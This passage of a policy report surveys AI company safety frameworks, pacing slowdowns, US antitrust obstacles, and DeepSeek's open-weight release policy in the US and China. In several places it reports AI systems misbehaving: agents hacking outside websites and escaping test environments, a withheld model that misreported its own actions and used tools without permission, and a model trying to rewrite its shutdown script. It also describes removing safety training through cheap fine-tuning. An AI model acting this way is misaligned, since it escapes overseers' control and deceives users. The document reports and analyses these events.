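The main Seoul promise, to publish a framework, is easier to check. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* counted at least 12 companies with published frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. CAICT's report counts 20 Seoul signatories by September 2025. Even if all 12 companies were signatories, about eight others would still have had no framework nine months after the deadline. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled its pledge.

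By July 2026 the leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had all published and updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. But it found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. It gave failing grades to the French developer Mistral, to DeepSeek and, despite its framework, to xAI.

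Companies can also be slow to keep their promises to governments. Leading developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the institute that access.

In China, DeepSeek published a risk management policy in early December 2026 (Ma 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*), although it had never signed the Seoul commitments.

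### Chinese safety tests, published and unpublished

Chinese companies rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and nine of those results were available by the day of release.

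Seven of the nine developers were among the first to sign the Chinese pledge, but these figures do not show that they broke it. They promised to test their models and tell the public about possible risks, but did not promise to publish the test results. Many of the models also came out before the pledge. Counting every release gives a small variant as much weight as a flagship model, which probably makes the record look worse than it is.

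Chinese officials see more than the public does, since companies must submit test results to the Cyberspace Administration before launching a chatbot. CAICT also runs its own tests. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine medium risk and four lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT has anonymised most of its results, so outsiders usually cannot tell which company has a problem.

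Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, similarly complains in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* that developers everywhere assess their own models without a common standard or independent verification. It therefore tests models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia's risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

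Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). If so, they will probably test their models for weapons risks or loss of control only when a regulator asks. Such a request may come soon. Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had begun to warn about loss of control and AI's use in biology.

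### The Shanghai framework

The Chinese document most like the American companies' frameworks is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. For each kind of danger, it sets a red line, a level of risk that no developer should accept, and a yellow line, an earlier point at which a developer should take more care.

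Testers use these lines to place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can release the model with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should add safeguards and control who uses the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The framework thus has a rule on stopping, which the Chinese companies' pledge lacks.

The two organisations then applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models. They tested for several risks, including whether models would deceive people strategically, do AI research without supervision, or help someone make weapons. They found that no model had crossed a red line, though some were in the yellow zone. Elmgren and colleagues call this a significant step forward for China and point out that the laboratory used the British institute's testing software.

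So far the only clear users of the framework are the organisations that wrote it, and no large Chinese company appears to have adopted it. It could still reach companies through a national technical standard, which would be much harder for them to avoid than a voluntary framework. The laboratory's director chairs a new national working group on AI safety standards, with CAICT as a vice-chair, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

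### Promises that companies rewrite

A company that wrote its own framework can change it whenever it likes. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. In February 2026 Anthropic went further. It had promised since 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In version 3.0 of its policy, it removed the commitment to do so regardless of what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

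Companies have also tightened their rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that might manipulate people on a large scale or resist operators' attempts to shut them down. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance had set up a safety department, and Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks.

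OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models on safety grounds later in 2026, so weaker wording does not always lead to weaker conduct. But a foreign government would struggle to plan around restraint that depends on a company's judgement at the time.

### Pledges in place of a treaty

Singer makes a modest case for matching pledges by American and Chinese companies, which he thinks could serve as "temporary scaffolding" until their governments build something permanent. The texts show that developers in both countries can use the same vocabulary for testing, transparency and security. A shared vocabulary would save negotiators time, and it makes it harder for either side to claim that the other's idea of safety is foreign.

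Despite the shared vocabulary, there is some disagreement about which dangers matter. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Even under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own threshold for intolerable risk, so one company could release a model that another considered intolerable without either breaking its commitments.

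Governments have turned parts of the pledges into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so foreign governments can at least learn of the change. China could do something similar through its filing system for chatbots.

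OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes also suggest why pledges cannot replace an agreement between governments. Both companies made their restraint depend more on what rivals did, but neither can bind a competitor in its own country, let alone one in China. Two governments could offer assurance that rivals would be restrained too, if they could enforce a common minimum at home. No such agreement was in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, so a Chinese official who had counted on that promise could not have invoked an agreement or pointed to an American rule that the company had broken.

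## The 2026 slowdowns by OpenAI and Anthropic and the antitrust suit against them

OpenAI and Anthropic had both loosened their written safety policies by early 2026. Later that year, however, OpenAI withheld a finished model and Anthropic postponed a training run, though no law required them to. Both called for an industry-wide slowdown, but American law may forbid rivals from agreeing to one, and customers have already sued four companies for allegedly making such an agreement.

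### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing, or "pacing", AI progress. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or explain how one would work.

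The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). By September it had more than 1,300, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. These leaders were asking the government for a way to slow their own companies down, because each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow."

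### A shelved model and a late training run

The year's first slowdowns followed accidents. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. Each paused training and largely resumed it after strengthening its safeguards. In the worst case, known as the Hugging Face incident after a company that hosts AI models, a group of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. On 12 September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

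On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). But the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks unaided, so OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month after GPT-6.1's planned launch.

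Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

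Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

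### How much time six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's 42-day training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is 5% to 7% of the length of the delay.

The group got this figure from its simulation of how quickly AI improves as AI systems take over more of the research. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its other research. Its staff and models can keep testing ideas until the run starts in January, so that run will presumably use better methods than a November run would have and make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly understates the delay.

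The 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland projects that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. On the same projections, that would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

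*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results, but it uses the same simulation, so it is not independent confirmation. According to the paper, a waiting period causes little delay because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

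All these figures depend on the group's view that AI will soon do most of the research. If large training runs matter more than the simulation assumes, Anthropic's delay could postpone dangerous capabilities by several weeks, though probably not much more than six. The estimate also measures only when those capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the time to prevent the theft of its next model, the benefit will be greater than that of a three-day postponement alone.

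### Why a developer hesitates to slow alone

Suppose two developers share a market worth 100. If both move at the same speed, each earns 50. If one slows down while the other races, the racer earns 80 and the slower company earns 20. Each racing company also adds a risk of disaster, which costs both companies an average of 20 each.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
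| A races | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B slows, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by slowing. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and nothing by slowing. A is better off racing in both cases, and so is B. They end up with 10 each, although they could have had 50 each if both had slowed.

A binding public rule changes the choice by penalising a company that races. Whatever the other company does, racing is worth 10 more than slowing, so an expected penalty above 10 makes slowing the better choice. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 40. A government that cannot see most training runs therefore needs much larger fines than one that inspects well. Each company can also slow down with less fear of losing customers, because it knows the other faces the same penalty.

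The example also helps explain why companies sometimes slow down alone. Each company races here because it gains 30 in business and loses only 20 from the risk it creates for itself. If the business at stake were 10, each would slow down whatever its rival did. OpenAI's decision in September probably fits this case. A model that misled its users would have damaged OpenAI's own reputation, and a replacement was only weeks away.

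Anthropic's delay may not have hurt the company much either. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has tried restraint that would make it lose its place among the leaders.

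Governments, like companies, must choose whether to pause when a rival might not. On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A law that bound every American developer would solve this problem among them but not between the United States and China.

### When slowing together is illegal

The two companies in the example could agree to slow down. In the United States that would be legally risky, because section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

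A plaintiff has to show an agreement. A company may slow down by itself, even if it hopes or expects that rivals will follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to sustain a lawsuit without facts that suggest they agreed.

If there was an agreement, the court asks what kind. Judges treat a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever its benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits to it. AI companies would ask for the second test, since improving a product more slowly is not quite the same as selling less of it. But an agreement to hold back technology can still lead to a lawsuit. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing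 pollution controls, and they settled without a trial.

Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. A court could give a similar answer to AI developers who made the same argument.

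Competitors may, however, jointly lobby the government for a law that would restrict them all. The Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since 1961, even when the law would reduce competition, so the employees' letter was probably lawful.

### The suit of 18 September

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier, and argue that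 slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable.

The subscribers object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. They do not object to a company that slows down on its own, and they accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The subscribers will probably find it hard to prove an agreement. A company can publicly support a rival's proposal without promising to carry it out, and Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. The slowdowns that followed do not look much like a joint plan either. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of that model's own faults and released a better one weeks later. Fortune reported that OpenAI also paused training for a second time in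 late September, after its agents again escaped a secure test environment.

The suit was eleven weeks old in early December. Courts often take many months to rule on whether an antitrust class action can go ahead, so the claims are probably still untested. But a losing company would owe three times the damages to a very large number of subscribers, so even a weak suit gives company lawyers a good reason to keep their executives from discussing a slowdown with rivals.

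### Exemption, guidance or mandate

The US government could deal with the antitrust problem in three ways.

| | Government lawsuits | Private lawsuits | Developers that refuse to slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | Blocked | Blocked | Remain free |
| Guidance from regulators | Unlikely while the guidance stands | Still possible | Remain free |
| Government mandate | No agreement to challenge | No agreement to challenge | Must comply |

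Amodei asked in September for the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them through a narrow waiver. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had backed a bill with a narrow exemption for developers that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The bill would probably not protect an agreement to slow down, which goes much further than sharing warnings.

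The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already offers something broader. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives the companies a legal defence against antitrust suits when they carry out those agreements. A president who considered uncontrolled AI a military danger could try this without waiting for Congress, but the companies would have to trust that judges would agree with him.

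Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Large developers would certainly gain from limits that they designed and smaller rivals had to accept. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* in November also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct, but it would not bind private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, or a later administration.

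A legal mandate avoids the antitrust problem because companies can obey a law without agreeing on anything with their rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company. It would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter rules, and companies could still be sued over harm they cause. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, supports both of these provisions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

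The political scientist Dave Karpf also favours public rules over self-regulation, but he does not want Amodei to set the pace. He points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. This is a fair reason to doubt the details of Amodei's plan, but a rule is not bad just because a company stands to gain from it.

A mandate also needs a limit that officials can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to push perplexity below an agreed level until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think this would help but warn that developers could cheat. For example, a model that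 never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still score badly on ordinary text. The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. If developers adopted Pachocki's limits by agreement, they would face the antitrust problem again.

The Trump administration has shown little interest in a mandate. When the president gathered technology executives at the White House on 29 September, his terms were to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Each company can legally police itself alone, but companies that do so together risk another antitrust suit.

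### China can convene its developers but has not slowed them

China also has a competition law that forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output or hold back new technology, but officials have much more control over how it applies. In July 2025 the industry ministry called in solar manufacturers and pressed them to retire outdated capacity. The following January the competition regulator warned makers of polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, not to fix output and prices among themselves. Chinese companies can evidently coordinate when the state wants them to, but not whenever they like. If the leadership wanted AI developers to slow down together, subscribers would have little hope of stopping the slowdown in court.

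There is no sign that it has wanted this. The recent caution at Z.ai and DeepSeek concerns releases. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu 2026) describes a policy of 3 December that lets DeepSeek withhold a model's parameters. No Chinese developer appears to have publicly postponed a training run for safety, as Anthropic did. Chinese companies also have less reason to postpone training, because Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, and a follower that keeps working while the leaders wait can catch up.

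### What a government could build on

Voluntary slowdowns help a government a little if it wants to impose a legal limit. They show that a frontier developer can stop a training run for weeks and survive, which makes it harder for companies to argue that a limit would destroy them. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as its employees. If a law later set a limit, evaluators like these could check whether companies complied.

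But like the written pledges, these slowdowns last only as long as the companies choose, so they are more useful as a guide to what a promise would have to cover. A ban on releasing dangerous models would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra from reaching customers, but OpenAI could still have used it to help build the next model. A limit on pretraining alone would allow the research that the AI Futures Project estimates makes up for nearly all of Anthropic's delay. A serious promise would also need to restrict research and internal use, which are much harder for a foreign government to see than a product launch.

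Antitrust law would be a smaller obstacle to a government's promise to slow AI development than it is to the companies' own plans. The government would need a law to bind unwilling developers, and with that law in place, developers would not need to agree among themselves to slow down.

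## Open-weight developers, university labs and startups: DeepSeek's release policy and the limits of legal thresholds

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within about 90 minutes because it could cut off access to every copy. DeepSeek cannot do that with most of its models, because it publishes their weights for anyone to download. A government that promises restraint therefore has to stop an open-weight model before its release. If the developer is a university or a small startup, the government may not know the model exists.

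### Why release is final

A company that hosts a model can screen questions and answers, ban users and withdraw the model. None of these protections comes with downloaded weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test its V4-Pro-0813 model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with DeepSeek's filters on and 40% of the time without them. Anyone running such a model from downloaded weights would get the version without filters.

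Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo this with a little more training. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which training on ten harmful examples broke a model's safety training for less than $0.20. The experiment used a closed OpenAI model and the company's own customisation service, so hosted models are vulnerable too. But OpenAI can close that service or ban the customer, whereas nobody can cut off access this way once a user has a model on their own computer.

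This would matter less if open-weight models were far behind. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. American developers have stronger models that they have not released, so the full gap is larger than these estimates.

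### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether to release a model. It covers four kinds of risk:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- help with chemical or biological weapons
- manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers
- loss of human control over an AI system.

For each risk, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger enough. Liu distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so.

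The company approves hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so a model may pass for only one. Before publishing weights, the company must test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. It then compares the model with the best existing open-weight models and the leading closed ones, and places it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
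|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At least as good as the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as good as the leading closed models | All weights stay private unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which the company records internally; the committee must also approve |

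DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier for each risk, rather than one based on its overall quality, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A mediocre chatbot that was unusually good at biology could therefore be assigned to L3. The red lines come from version 2.0 of the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, so at least one large Chinese developer has now adopted part of that framework.

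DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It may invite outside experts but does not have to. DeepSeek keeps its safety testers separate from the teams that manage releases, which should help a little. But the committee's members work for a company that wants to release models, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders would see only a statement, released with each model, that lists the risks examined, the main results and the reasons for release.

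Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, and relies on copies that other people had saved. DeepSeek may have been correcting the document or withdrawing it. Either way, a foreign government could hardly build an agreement on a policy that DeepSeek can take down overnight.

### How a model changes tier without changing

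Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that completes 70 of 100 tasks in a cyberattack test. Over the next few months, its rivals release better models while DeepSeek leaves its own unchanged.

| | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 | 68 | L3 |
| April | 63 | 80 | L2 |
| August | 74 | 90 | L1 |

In January, DeepSeek may publish a model's weights only if it can show a safety margin. In April, it needs safeguards and the committee's approval. In August, a routine assessment is enough, although the model can still break into as many systems as it could in January.

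A model that matches today's best closed models will fall to L1 once open-weight models surpass it. Raschka estimates this takes about three months, and Epoch's figure for cybersecurity is six or seven. For many models, the policy will therefore amount to a few months' delay.

Comparing models in this way has a sensible rationale. If criminals can already download something better, one more model adds little danger, and withholding it deprives researchers and defenders of a useful tool. DeepSeek's assessors are supposed to record the cumulative effect of releases as well as the extra risk from each one. The red lines stay the same when a rival releases a model.

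But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only for models in L2 and L3. If a careless developer published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could put a slightly weaker one in L1 and skip the analysis, so restraint across the field would depend on the least careful developer. DeepSeek could still decide after a routine assessment that the risk was unacceptable.

The comparison can also make the policy stricter. If American companies slowed down and the best closed model stayed at 68, DeepSeek's next few models would reach L3, and DeepSeek would have to justify publishing them. The American slowdown would then lead to some Chinese restraint without a treaty, but only in publishing weights, since the tiers do not stop DeepSeek from training a stronger model or using it internally.

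Other Chinese companies have taken narrower steps. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make publishing the weights safer. This could be more durable than a filter if other people cannot easily train the ability back in.

### Beijing has not decided

Chinese officials are considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. The commerce ministry discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies in June and early July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law. They had not decided whether to act or how broad any restrictions would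 be.

A roundtable of Chinese legal experts had proposed a more detailed scheme in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file some information, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive models would stay private or within China. Keeping open weights within China would be hard to enforce, because one person who took a copy abroad could give it to everyone else. In practice, Beijing would have to keep the weights private or license them to a few trusted Chinese users.

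The main aim of these talks, as with the Manus order, was to keep technology in China. Officials also feared that Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese computer systems. They could address both concerns without making a Chinese company stop developing a dangerous model, but a ban on publishing weights would limit their spread whatever the motive.

On 17 July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who concluded that this settled the matter in favour of open weights. He points out that Xi's next theme was security and controllability, and that the speech ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 Chinese government plan, written before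 the current kind of language model existed.

Webster argues that Beijing can certainly stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and that since it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, it must not have considered the risk unacceptable. The first claim is convincing, given what happened to Ant Group, Didi and Manus. But the officials with the power to stop the releases may not have assessed the risk properly, since the Asia Society found that they lack expertise in frontier risks.

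Open release also benefits China. Webster notes that it has put Chinese models into use around the world, helped startups attract money and staff, and undercut American companies on price. It suits developers with too few chips to serve all their users, since people who download a model run it on their own hardware. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that government support had contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open-weight models but was not guaranteed to continue.

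Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind, because people in China would still have to spread their message over closely monitored networks. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to. The China scholar Mark Witzke similarly told Shen (2026) that Beijing might find models with abilities like Mythos's too dangerous to release openly. If either is right, Beijing could come to want a limit on open weights for its own protection, which would make a promise to Washington much more credible.

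### Washington encourages open models

The US government has not tried to stop American companies from publishing weights. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised the Biden administration to monitor the risks of open models but not to restrict them yet. The Trump administration went further in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which calls for leading American open models and says the government should create a supportive environment for them. One reason for this support is competition with China, since companies and universities abroad will build on whichever good models they can download. The plan leaves each developer to decide whether to publish.

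Even a government that changed its mind would have trouble using its existing powers. American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public, so a letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic could not recall weights that anyone can download. The rescinded Biden rule on model parameters also exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one. The American limit, like DeepSeek's, would therefore have risen as competing models improved.

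A new law against publishing weights might also face a free-speech challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read, but a developer would have good reason to try it.

### Whom the laws leave out

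Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three leave out most small developers. California's transparency act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in the developer's later modifications. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both effective at the start of 2027, follow the same pattern.

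Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation. In 2028, Illinois will also become the first state to require an annual independent audit. These are mainly disclosure laws, and they do not set a level of danger at which a company must stop training. Congress could override them.

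The revenue test excludes well-funded companies with few sales. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without offering a product. If a company like that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, California would require it to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but not to publish a safety framework. It would have to publish a report on the model only when it released the model.

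China's filing rules have a similar gap. They regulate services and exempt AI that the developer does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that only posted weights on a foreign website could argue that it had nothing to file. In both countries, then, a developer takes on most of its legal duties by succeeding commercially, whether or not it has built something dangerous.

The computing threshold fits current models badly. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations as Kaplan does, most of those models were not legally frontier models.

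Anthropic probably remains covered, because "most" implies that it trained at least one model above the threshold. It also publishes safety information about models that the law may not cover. But a competitor that reached the same capability without crossing 10^26 would have no obligations under these laws, however large its revenue. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training computation had usually been too high. A foreign government trying to verify a computing limit from outside would presumably make similar mistakes.

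A government could instead define dangerous models by what they can do, as the National Security Agency does under Trump's executive order. That would cover an efficient model that falls below a computing threshold. But somebody has to test a model to learn what it can do, so a small developer could still avoid the rules by telling nobody about its model.

### What a small laboratory can train

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Apertus, an open model released in September 2025 by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about half as many, because it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each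 token.

| Training run or legal limit | Operations |
|---|---|
| s1, a reasoning model that Stanford researchers adapted from one of Alibaba's (2025) | about 2.5 × 10^19 |
| Ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 |
| Trinity Large, from the American startup Arcee AI (2026) | about 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus (2025) | about 6.3 × 10^24 |
| EU presumption that a model poses systemic risk | 10^25 |
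| Frontier model under the US state laws | 10^26 |

The draft treaty would have banned Trinity Large, DeepSeek-V3 and Apertus, though all three fall far below the American thresholds. Arcee, the startup that built Trinity Large, had only about 30 employees and spent about $20 million on its models. None of the three models was at the frontier by late 2026, but Trinity Large and the Swiss-built Apertus show that startups and universities can carry out training runs that a strict agreement would have to prevent.

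Some academic computers could go further. Horizon, a supercomputer for researchers at the University of Texas, was designed with 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each a little more than twice as fast as an H100. At half its top speed, each chip would perform a little over 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so the whole machine could perform 10^26 operations in four to five months if it did nothing else. Its managers would be unlikely to give one project the whole machine for that long, and the university would also need the data and engineers to use it well.

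Better methods will make such runs more useful. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, training a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, less than the Swiss universities used in 2025.

### Chips and cloud services

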